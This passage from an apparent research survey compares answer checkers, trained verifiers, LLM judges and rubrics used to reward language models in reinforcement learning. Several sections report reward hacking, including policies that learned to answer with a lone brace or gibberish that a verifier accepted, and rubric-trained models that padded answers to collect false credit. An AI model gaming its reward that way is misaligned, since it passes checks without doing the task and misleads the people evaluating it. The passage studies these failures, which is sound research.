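The untrained model halved the rejections of right answers and raised accuracy by 2.3 points, but training took 25.7% longer. The gap to the rule-only run didn't close as training continued, which suggests that the rule lowered final accuracy, although a run lasted only about three days. The gain ranged from 0.3 points on OlympiadBench to 5.1 on AIME 2024. AIME answers are whole numbers, which a rule can easily grade, so the policy probably did solve more of those problems. General-verifier rejected fewer than half as many right answers as the untrained model, but the policy trained with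 it scored slightly lower.

The run with the fine-tuned model went wrong after about 450 steps. The training reward jumped, but GPT-4o's scores for the same policy later fell steeply, and test accuracy collapsed. The 55.6% in the table comes from the best checkpoint, so it doesn't reflect the collapse. The policy had learned to give a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of gibberish as its final answer, because the verifier accepted it.

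The same verifier failed on two other training sets. On Skywork-OR1, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's at about step 400, and the policy's best accuracy was 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for Math-Verify alone. On WebInstruct-Verified, the two rewards diverged after about 200 steps, and the policy scored 35.9% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, slightly below its starting score of 36.4%.

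Training with General-verifier gave higher accuracy than training with the rule-based Math-Verify on both datasets, 60.6% against 58.7% on one and 45.0% against 41.4% on the other, WebInstruct-Verified. The gain was larger on WebInstruct-Verified, where Math-Verify rejects about half of all correct answers, but it was measured on GPQA-Diamond, where 3.6 points is only about seven questions.

### Why better test accuracy didn't prevent hacking

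Fine-tuning had improved the verifier on answers that Math-Verify rejected. It recognised 62% of the right ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%. But the test measured errors on ordinary answers, which came from models' attempts to solve the problems. Few if any of these answers would have consisted of a single brace, the kind of unusual answer that training rewarded the policy for finding.

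Huang and colleagues then gave the verifiers deliberately meaningless or misleading answers. The table shows how often each verifier accepted them.

| Verifier | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Misleading opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| Fine-tuned model | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% |
| General-verifier | 5.9% | 18.1% | 22.1% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

With an acceptance rate of 29.5%, hacking earns more reward on hard problems than trying to solve them. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, an empty symbol earns a reward about three times as often as an attempt to solve it.

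These rates don't explain why only one verifier failed. The untrained model accepted empty symbols almost as often as the fine-tuned one, and gibberish more often, yet its run showed no hacking. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the untrained verifier, but the same starting policy exploited the fine-tuned one. The prompts may have mattered, since only the one for untrained verifiers included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers, such as random strings. The policy may also have found a symbol that worked in only one run by chance, and the paper reports no repeat runs.

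xVerify, a published family of trained verifiers, gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Huang and colleagues think this makes it harder to mislead. When they trained a policy with Math-Verify and the 3-billion-parameter xVerify, the average training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. The policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, against 15.3% with Math-Verify alone and 20.4% with the untrained model.

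xVerify therefore gained only 1.3 points over the untrained model, although it was much better at classification. Of the right answers that Math-Verify had rejected, it recognised 78%, compared with 49%. The likely reason is that the rule had already handled most answers. On DeepScaleR, the complete hybrid accepted 97.7% of right answers with xVerify and 96.8% with the untrained model, a difference of less than one in a hundred.

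### TinyV: a second look at rejected answers

Xu and colleagues built a hybrid that needs less compute. When Prime Verifier rejects an answer, TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on 159,000 labelled examples, judges it by replying only "True" or "False". This added 6% to the time per training step. A version that wrote an analysis before its verdict gave similar accuracy, but training time rose from 18.7 to 53.7 hours.

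The rule's errors did the most harm early in training. Prime Verifier found no right answer among the eight rollouts for 50% of prompts, but when language models rechecked the rollouts, only 35% of prompts had none. For the other 15% of prompts, the policy had solved the problem at least once but learned nothing, because all eight rewards were zero. Gradient corrections can't fix this, since identical verdicts don't show which answers are right. The gap between the two percentages narrowed later in training.

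Xu and colleagues' learning curves rise faster with TinyV, though they don't quantify the speed-up. They also present a theorem that a policy trained with correct rewards changes more at each step than one trained with false negatives. But a larger change isn't necessarily a larger improvement, so the learning curves are better evidence.

The table shows final accuracy for two policies, each trained with Prime Verifier alone and with TinyV added.

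| Policy and verifier | HardVerify-Math | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rule | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% |

The average gains are 2.6 and 2.8 points. Gupta and Joshi classify the rule's effect here as a delay followed by a lower end point. But much of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because Prime Verifier had wrongly rejected an answer to each. Without that set, the gains are 0.2 and 1.6 points. The training problems had also produced false negatives before, so the experiment tests TinyV where it should help most.

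A developer could instead drop problems whose answers are hard to check. Xu and colleagues tried this by training on 5,000 DeepScaleR problems with simple answers, using only Prime Verifier. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then averaged 56.9% on the three ordinary tests, the same as with TinyV, but scored 13 points lower on HardVerify-Math. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse than with TinyV on the ordinary tests and 16 points worse on HardVerify-Math.

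### Can a benchmark identify a good judge?

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, tested whether a judge's accuracy on fixed answers predicts how well it trains a policy. Their benchmark has 1,000 questions with reference answers, each paired with one right and one wrong response that people had labelled. Because exactly half of the responses are right, accuracy converts directly into Youden's index, provided that the judge always gives a verdict:

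$$J=2\times\text{accuracy}-1$$

An accuracy of 81% corresponds to $J=0.62$, and 92% to $J=0.84$.

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, using five verifiers in turn.

| Verifier | Accuracy on VerifyBench | $J$ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61% | 0.22 |
| Math-Verify | 67% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95% | 0.90 |

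They report significant gains with the two judges above 90% and warn that weaker ones may make the policy worse. Their discussion gives no separate result for the 81% judge, so it doesn't establish a threshold between 81% and 92%. All five verifiers have a positive $J$, so if their errors were random, the learning equation would predict improvement with each. If a weak judge does lower accuracy, its errors are probably systematic.

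The overall score can also mislead developers whose problems are all numerical. Math-Verify gets 86% on numbers, but its overall score is only 67% because it gets 55% on multiple-choice answers and 52% on free text, barely better than guessing.

The ranking changes on VerifyBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 responses on which strong judges had disagreed. Math-Verify scores 76.0%, ahead of Qwen3-4B with 72.4% and Qwen3-1.7B with 51.5%. But 70.9% of these responses are wrong, so the conversion to $J$ doesn't work here, and a verifier that rejected everything would score 70.9%.

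A different benchmark, also called *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), contains 3,989 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with one response from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. It compares verifiers by how well they classify these fixed responses. Specialised verifiers were usually more accurate than general language models but rejected more correct answers. The 9-billion-parameter xVerify reached 89% accuracy overall. That comparison limited verdicts to eight tokens, which disadvantages models that reason before answering.

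### Gain for the extra cost

The hybrids from Huang et al. and Xu et al. both use models with 1.5 billion parameters, but TinyV, the one from Xu et al., writes only one word per verdict, which probably explains much of why it adds less time. The table shows each gain divided by the percentage of extra time.

| Hybrid, policy and tests | Extra time | Average gain in points | Gain per 1% extra time |
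|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, six tests | 25.7% | 2.3 | 0.09 |
| TinyV, Qwen2.5-7B, all four tests | 6% | 2.6 | 0.44 |
| The same without HardVerify-Math | 6% | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| TinyV, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, all four tests | 6% | 2.8 | 0.47 |
| The same without HardVerify-Math | 6% | 1.6 | 0.27 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, TinyV is about five times as cost-effective as the untrained model if the comparison includes HardVerify-Math, but only about a third as cost-effective if it doesn't. Yan and colleagues don't report how much extra compute their judges use, but they note that a judge that generates text can use about as much as the rollouts.

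The choice of grader also makes the comparison less certain. Xu and colleagues used a language model to grade HardVerify-Math and Prime Verifier to grade the other tests. A policy trained with Prime Verifier may learn to write answers in forms that it accepts, so those tests could understate TinyV's benefit. HardVerify-Math could overstate it, because language models labelled TinyV's training data, and the grader may be lenient in the same ways as TinyV. Huang and colleagues based their grading on the Qwen team's evaluation code, which has its own matching rules. The studies therefore can't show which hybrid gives more benefit for the compute it uses, or how much of each gain comes from solving more problems rather than writing answers that the grader accepts. Researchers could separate these two effects by having people grade the same final answers from all the policies.

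## One verifier used both to train and to pick answers

A developer can use a verifier to score rollouts during training, or to pick the best of several answers from a finished model, which is called best-of-n. Best-of-n takes far less compute to test because it needs no training run. Choosing a training reward by its best-of-n results works only if a verifier's errors do similar damage in both uses.

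### One checker, degraded in the same way for both uses

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, degraded an exact answer checker for GSM8K in two ways. One version reversed each verdict with a fixed probability. The other accepted any response in the required format, whatever the answer. For selection, OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, wrote 32 answers to each of 512 questions, and each checker picked one answer per question. For training, the same checkers supplied the reward for 80 steps of GRPO, and the exact checker graded the resulting policies on 1,319 test questions.

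| Checker | Best-of-32 | Share of gain kept | After training | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.9% | | 18.3% | |
| Exact | 77.2% | 100% | 44.4% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 57% | 42.1%, 45.9% | 91%, 106% |
| Format only | 21.3% | 1% | 26.0%, 22.5% | 30%, 16% |

With 30% of the verifier's verdicts flipped, using it to pick answers kept 14% of the gain from selection. Hou couldn't run the final test on the policies trained with the same share of verdicts flipped, but on validation questions after 60 training steps, they had kept 61% and 83% of their gains.

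These results come from one small model on one easy task, with two training runs per noisy setting and only one with the exact checker. The two runs with 10% flips ended 3.8 points apart, so variation between runs could easily hide a loss of a tenth of the training gain. The percentages also refer to gains of different sizes, 56 points for selection and 26 for training. With 10% flips, selection still added 32 points, while training added 24 in one run and 28 in the other.

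Much of the training gain may also have little to do with correct verdicts. On the validation questions, the untrained model was right 21% of the time when Hou sampled its answers at random, but 42% when it always chose the most probable token. Training with the exact checker raised accuracy under most-probable-token decoding only to 53%. So a large part of the 26-point gain probably comes from the policy answering less randomly.

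### Why selection lost more

Hou's first explanation is that training averages over many of the checker's scores, while selection depends on one. The checker scored about 20,000 rollouts over 80 training steps, so independent errors largely cancel. Selection keeps only the top answer, and Hou argues that scores are closest together near the top, so a small error can change which answer is picked.

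The point about averaging is sound, but the one about close scores doesn't apply to this experiment, because the checker only accepts or rejects answers and doesn't rank the ones it accepts. The final answer is picked at random from those, so accuracy depends on what share of them are right.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived a formula for this case. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and the verifier accepts a share $s$ of all its answers, the chance of submitting a right answer is

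$$\frac{p\,(1-\mathrm{FN})}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^n\big),\qquad s=p\,(1-\mathrm{FN})+(1-p)\,\mathrm{FP}$$

The fraction is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. The other factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, selecting from 32 answers with a perfect verifier succeeds 81% of the time. If the verifier flips 10% of its verdicts, selection succeeds 32% of the time, and more samples don't help because only 32% of the accepted answers are right.

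This explains Hou's results without relying on close scores. Averaged over a spread of question difficulties fitted to the 20.9% and 77.2% in the table, the formula gives about 52% with 10% flips and 32% with 30% flips, while Hou measured 53% and 29%. It also explains the format check. About 94% of the untrained model's answers had the right format, so picking among them was almost the same as picking at random.

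Training has no such cap when errors are random and $J$ is positive, since the average update still favours right answers. But real verifiers' errors are often not independent. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking a majority vote over more judges can then lower the precision, which happens whenever the vote raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones.

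### Normalisation doesn't remove the noise

Hou's second explanation is mathematical. Flipping a share $\epsilon$ of verdicts shrinks the gap between the average rewards of right and wrong answers from 1 to $1-2\epsilon$. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, shrinking all of those rewards by the same factor leaves the advantages unchanged. Hou therefore concludes that the division removes the effect of the smaller gap "exactly", leaving only some extra random variation.

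The conclusion doesn't follow, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the actual rewards, which are still zeros and ones. The table compares the two cases for a question that the policy solves half the time.

| Rewards | Right answer | Wrong answer | Standard deviation | Advantage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Every reward shrunk | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
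| 10% of verdicts flipped | 0.9 on average | 0.1 on average | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Hou's argument applies to the rewards in the middle row, but the experiment used those in the last row. Their variance of 0.25 consists of 0.16 from real differences between answers and 0.09 from the flips. Dividing by the standard deviation does not restore any of the gap, which falls to 0.8 of its clean value. When the policy solves only a fifth of its questions, the gap falls further, to about 0.73, because flips then raise the standard deviation.

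Hou adds that the Adam optimiser cancels any remaining change of scale because it divides by the recent size of the gradients. This would be true if flips multiplied every gradient by 0.8, but part of a gradient's size comes from random variation between batches, which flips don't reduce. Suppose a parameter's gradient averages 1 with a standard deviation of 3. Its typical size is $\sqrt{1+9}=3.16$, so the average step after division is 0.316. With flips, the average gradient is 0.8 and the standard deviation stays near 3, so the average step is 0.258, about 82% of what it was. Adam can restore the overall length of the updates, but noise then makes up a larger share of them.

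A simple delay explains the training results well enough. At 0.8 of the clean speed, 80 noisy steps are equivalent to about 64 clean ones. On the validation questions, the run with the exact checker scored 51.7% at step 60 and 52.6% at step 80, so a delay of 16 steps would lower the score by less than a point. Hou treats the larger loss at 30% flips as support for the cancellation argument, but a longer delay would also produce a larger loss. A run with flipped verdicts and no division by the standard deviation would help distinguish the two explanations, but Hou left out the division only with the exact checker.

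### Which part of the error curve matters

Many verifiers give a score instead of a verdict, and a developer can make them stricter by raising the cutoff for acceptance. The ROC curve shows the trade-off by plotting the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted at every cutoff. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half.

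Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that different parts of this curve determine best-of-n accuracy at different values of $n$. If the model is right with probability $p$, then

$$\text{best-of-2}=p^2+2p(1-p)\,\mathrm{AUC},\qquad \text{best-of-}n\;\to\;\frac{m\,p}{m\,p+1-p}$$

where $m$ is the slope of the curve at its starting point, under the strictest cutoffs. With two answers, the whole area counts. With very many answers, only the highest scores matter, and $m$ is the factor by which right answers are more likely than wrong ones to get them.

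For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the area is $(1+J)/2$, so two verifiers with the same $J$ give the same best-of-2 accuracy, but their best-of-$n$ accuracy can differ widely at large $n$. The table compares two such verifiers on a question that the model solves 20% of the time. The last row uses Rad and colleagues' learning equation, which assumes random errors.

| | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
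|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 50% | 100% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 5% | 55% |
| Youden's index $J$ | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Best-of-2 accuracy | 27% | 27% |
| Best-of-n accuracy for very large $n$ | 71% | 31% |
| Learning speed compared with a perfect verifier | 52% | 38% |

Arunkumar and colleagues use one number, the rate at which a verifier prefers the worse of two answers, to measure error in both best-of-n selection and the sign of the advantages in training. Dorner and colleagues' result implies that, for right-or-wrong answers, this is exact at $n=2$ but not at larger $n$.

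Even a verifier's best-of-$n$ performance with a few answers may not predict its performance with many. Dorner and colleagues proved that results at small $n$ generally don't determine the limit as $n$ grows. In their example on GSM8K, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers when they chose among a few answers, but the larger model did better as the number grew.

The limit for very large $n$ may also apply to training. Dorner and colleagues considered a reward of 1 for every answer the verifier scores above a cutoff and 0 for all others. As the KL penalty approaches zero, the optimal policy writes only accepted answers, in the same relative proportions as the starting model. Its accuracy therefore equals the verifier's precision, which is 71% for one verifier in the table and 31% for the other.

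The theory of random errors predicts that the policy approaches 100% accuracy whenever $J$ is positive. It doesn't apply here, because a wrong answer that passes every time earns as much reward as a right one. With Hou's flips, too, the same response always got the same verdict. But training ran for only 80 steps of 32 questions each, which can cover at most 2,560 of the 6,400 training questions, so the policy had little chance to learn which wrong responses passed.

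### Two verifiers for software agents

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compares two verifiers that were almost equally good at picking answers but had opposite effects in training. Each reads the record of a coding agent's attempt to fix a software issue and estimates the probability that the fix works. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues, using verifier A to pick among attempts raised the share solved by 4.7 percentage points, and using verifier B raised it by 4.5. In reinforcement learning, the policy trained with A improved steadily, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

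Shum and colleagues attribute this to two properties that selection results don't show. One is AUC, which was 0.095 higher for A. The other is calibration. If a verifier is well calibrated, about 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 succeed. To measure calibration error, they sorted attempts into ten groups by score and averaged the gap between each group's mean score and its success rate. The error was three times as large for B as for A.

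The experiment can't separate the effects of the two properties. The verifiers also differed in their training data. A's had two successful attempts for each failed one and came from several sources, while B's had one successful attempt for every four failed ones and came from a single source.

Calibration itself may not matter much. The training algorithm normalises scores within each group, as GRPO does, so halving every score would ruin calibration without changing the updates. Good calibration also isn't enough for the policy to learn. Shum and colleagues argue that a calibrated score gives the same expected update as the true verdicts, but a verifier that gave every attempt the policy's average success rate would be perfectly calibrated, and the policy would learn nothing from it.

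AUC is a more plausible cause, but Shum and colleagues calculated it over attempts at all 500 issues together. A verifier can get a higher AUC by giving higher scores to attempts at easy issues. This doesn't help in training, because the algorithm compares only attempts at the same issue. In a separate analysis of SWE-bench Verified data, Iyengar measured an AUC of 0.79 across issues and 0.75 within individual issues.

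The final verifier, SWE-RM, does well on all three measures. The table compares it with two earlier verifiers on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, a coding model that solves 51.6% of the issues in a single attempt.

| Verifier | AUC | Calibration error | Best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 0.223 | 51.2% |
| DeepSWE | 0.758 | 0.124 | 53.2% |
| SWE-RM | 0.783 | 0.051 | 62.0% |

The SWE-Gym verifier has nearly the same AUC as SWE-RM but gives no benefit when used to pick answers. This can happen if a verifier's errors are concentrated among its highest scores. The verifier's 32,000-token limit may also explain the result, since Shum and colleagues found that only 12.5% of attempts fit within that length.

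The training reward was the sum of SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, and a reward based on unit tests. The policy trained on this sum solved 54.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for the policy trained on the tests alone, a difference of 15 issues. With SWE-RM's score alone, the policy improved faster at first but did less well in later stages. Another policy was trained with a different verifier, which was about as good as SWE-RM at picking answers but had a lower AUC and worse calibration. That policy solved 21.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Multilingual, compared with 33.0% for the policy trained with SWE-RM alone.

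A reward model's score can add to unit tests because it distinguishes between attempts that all pass or all fail, and because the tests are often faulty. It may add nothing to an exact checker. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combined an exact answer check with a reward model that estimates whether a mathematics solution is correct. Such models are useful for selecting answers, but the policy trained with the combination was no better than one trained with the answer check alone.

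### Predicting the training result

Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always best for choosing among answers, but training with it can still be slow if its scores are close together. In the largest direct comparison of the two uses, Malik and colleagues tested 17 reward models with both PPO and best-of-16. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.85 across all 17 models, but this depends on the three with deliberately corrupted data. Without those three, the correlation is −0.54, mainly because of the mismatched Llama-based reward models. A best-of-n test can therefore rule out a broken reward model, but in this set it didn't help choose among the working ones for PPO.

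Accuracy on single answers has predicted training results better in at least one case. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for verifiers in mathematics and engineering, reports that verifier accuracy explained 94% of the variation in final performance for a policy with 8 billion parameters and 92% for one with 14 billion. The most accurate verifier raised the larger policy from 24.8% to 47.1%. Verifier size was a poor predictor, since a policy trained with a general 4-billion-parameter model reached 42.2%, while one trained with a specialised 32-billion-parameter verifier reached 40.7%.

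*Aletheia* (2026), a test set for code verifiers, uses a separate measure for each purpose. It scores verifiers on how often they pick the best program, as a guide to best-of-n, and on how well they rank all the candidates, as a guide to training. The ranking measure is closer to what GRPO uses, because every rollout in a group affects the update. *Aletheia* uses it as a substitute for training runs because it takes less compute, so how well it predicts training results still needs testing.

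## Language-model judges, rubrics and step-by-step scorers

For medical advice, essays and other tasks without an answer key, developers can use a language model as a judge instead of a preference reward model. The simplest judge reads the prompt and the answer and gives a grade, for example from 1 to 10. A rubric gives the judge weighted criteria for that prompt, such as "says when to see a doctor". A checklist does the same with yes-or-no questions. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning.

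If the judge decides separately whether an answer meets each criterion, the reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a rubric for treating a minor burn gives 5 points for advising cool running water, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for warning against ice. An answer that covers only the water and the ice should earn 7 of the 10 points, or 0.7. If the judge mistakes a vague remark about being careful for advice on when to see a doctor, the answer wrongly earns 1. Another answer might meet all three criteria but add a false claim about antibiotics. It also earns 1, even though the judge applied the rubric correctly, because the rubric doesn't penalise false claims. A more accurate judge would correct the first score but not the second.

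### Weak and strong judges with the same rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two faults separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, running each domain once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They also had a panel of three leading models score the same answers against the same rubrics, but did not use those scores in training.

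The table shows how often each judge disagreed with the panel's majority on the untrained policy's answers. The error columns are shares of all criteria. The estimates of Youden's index $J$ assume that the answers met 30% of the criteria, which is roughly what the panel found before training.

| Judge and domain | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected | Approximate $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.63 |
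| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.57 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 0.84 |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. The same happened with the small model verifier for Python programs and the fine-tuned verifier for mathematics. If the judges' errors were random, even the weaker judge would mainly slow learning, so this pattern suggests that the errors were not purely random.

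Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Some of the growth could occur without new exploitation, because mistakes make up more of the new credits once real improvement slows. However, the widening gap between the two rewards shows that false credits were also accumulating. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar increase of about 25 points with the weaker judge.

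The medical policies also took HealthBench, a test that uses rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded their answers to 1,000 of its questions.

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 50 | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

Policies trained with either judge did equally well for the first 50 steps. The policy trained with the weaker judge then peaked at step 200 and lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450. This resembles the curves of Gao and colleagues, where a better reward model hardly changes early learning but makes the peak higher and later. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

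They also classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In about a third of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In another third, the judge credited something the answer implied but never stated. In the rest, the answer was on topic but not precise enough. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions, so a second judge might not catch the first one's errors.

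### Detecting the peak without a panel

Asking three large models to grade every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that requires only the policy. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then compare how probable it finds those answers with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\text{average log-probability without the rubric}-\text{average log-probability with it}$$

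$\Delta$ is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same responses without seeing the rubric as it would with the rubric. In each of the four main runs, $\Delta$ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 or higher, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it didn't show when the panel's score had started to fall.

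In medicine, the panel gave the untrained policy 0.75 when its prompt included the rubric and 0.25 when it didn't. Training with the weaker judge never raised the score without the rubric above about 0.38. Much of what the policy has to learn is therefore which points a rubric is likely to include. $\Delta$ can't be used to find faults in the rubric, because its comparison answers follow the same rubric.

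### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such faults by comparing answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. In medicine, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it did not.

The models without rubrics also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The rubrics explain much of this pattern, since 90.2% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to errors and other things to avoid. It is easy to list the facts that belong in an answer but impossible to list every potential error.

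The 78.4% probably overstates the harm. The models judging without a rubric were told to rate conciseness separately and to rank a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. On HealthBench questions, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original questions, and its score under the physicians' rubrics rose by almost half. No people compared the answers directly, so it is unknown whether patients or doctors would prefer the trained policy.

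In an evaluation of all four main runs, training with a better judge (GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-4o-mini) reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The remaining fall must come from the rubric, the judge's remaining errors or the way the models rated the answers, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. Training again with more weight on errors and irrelevant material would test whether the rubric is responsible.

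### Rubrics written with and without a reference answer

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues tested how the source of the criteria affects training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and evaluated it on 1,000 others. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in every run. In the rubric runs, it read the whole rubric and gave one grade from 1 to 10, which worked better than adding up weighted scores for each criterion.

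| What the judge received | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Giving a model the reference answer when it wrote the rubric raised the score by 3.9 points, though part of this gain could come from using a better model to write the criteria. Without reference answers, rubrics by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, compared with 32.4% for rubrics by o3-mini, the model that wrote the rubrics for the 35.9% result. A fixed set of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, worked less well than criteria written for each prompt.

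Rubrics also helped small judges, but by varying amounts. In separate runs on medical questions, a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%. Judge size therefore didn't reliably predict the policy's score.

These gains may be overstated. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the test answers, so a policy that learned to exploit its errors would also score well on the test. Mahmoud and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later used GPT-4o-mini as their weak judge. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that provides a more independent check, the policy trained with rubrics scored about 7% higher in relative terms than the one trained on grades without rubrics.

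The HealthBench score was 37.2% with or without the criteria about common mistakes. These criteria may still be useful, because HealthBench gives about three quarters of its weight to things an answer should contain and so may not measure the harm they should prevent.

### A checklist that scored lower but trained better

A judge can do worse than another on a standard benchmark and still train a better policy. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 user requests. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored two answers to each request on every checklist item, scoring each item 25 times to reduce noise. If a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word, the program's result counted too. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on the 40%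 of answer pairs that differed most on at least one item.

On RewardBench, the checklist scorer got 71% on safety and 89% on reasoning, while the Skywork reward model got 93% and 98%. The next table shows the trained policies' scores on five instruction-following tests, in rounded percentages.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
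| None (starting model) | 77 | 78 | 71 | 51 | 36 |
| Skywork | 76 | 82 | 70 | 55 | 42 |
| ArmoRM | 76 | 84 | 70 | 51 | 38 |
| 72B judge without a checklist | 75 | 76 | 70 | 51 | 33 |
| 72B judge with checklists and programs | 79 | 84 | 75 | 55 | 37 |

The checklist was the only method that improved scores on every test, although Skywork did clearly better on AlpacaEval. The methods in the last two rows use the same judge model and number of samples, so the difference between their scores comes from the checklists and programs. On FollowBench, removing the programs lowered the score by only 1.5 points, which suggests that the checklists accounted for most of the gain there.

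The contrast with RewardBench is less surprising given that the checklist scorer did worst on safety, which these five tests don't primarily measure. Training with DPO also gave the policy less opportunity to exploit the scorer's errors.

Early versions of the checklists sometimes led the policy to write an overview of a response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues fixed this by adding a requirement to every checklist that the response answer directly, without irrelevant material.

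### Judges that reason before they score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge trains better policies if it writes out its reasoning before grading. As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a strong model, here gpt-oss-120b, simulated the true reward. It graded answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used these grades to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most of the reasoning judges also learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. The researchers then used the judges to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps with no KL penalty.

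Agreement with gpt-oss-120b didn't predict the outcome. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement | gpt-oss-120b's score for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on grades only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, also trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
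| 8B, reasoning, also trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

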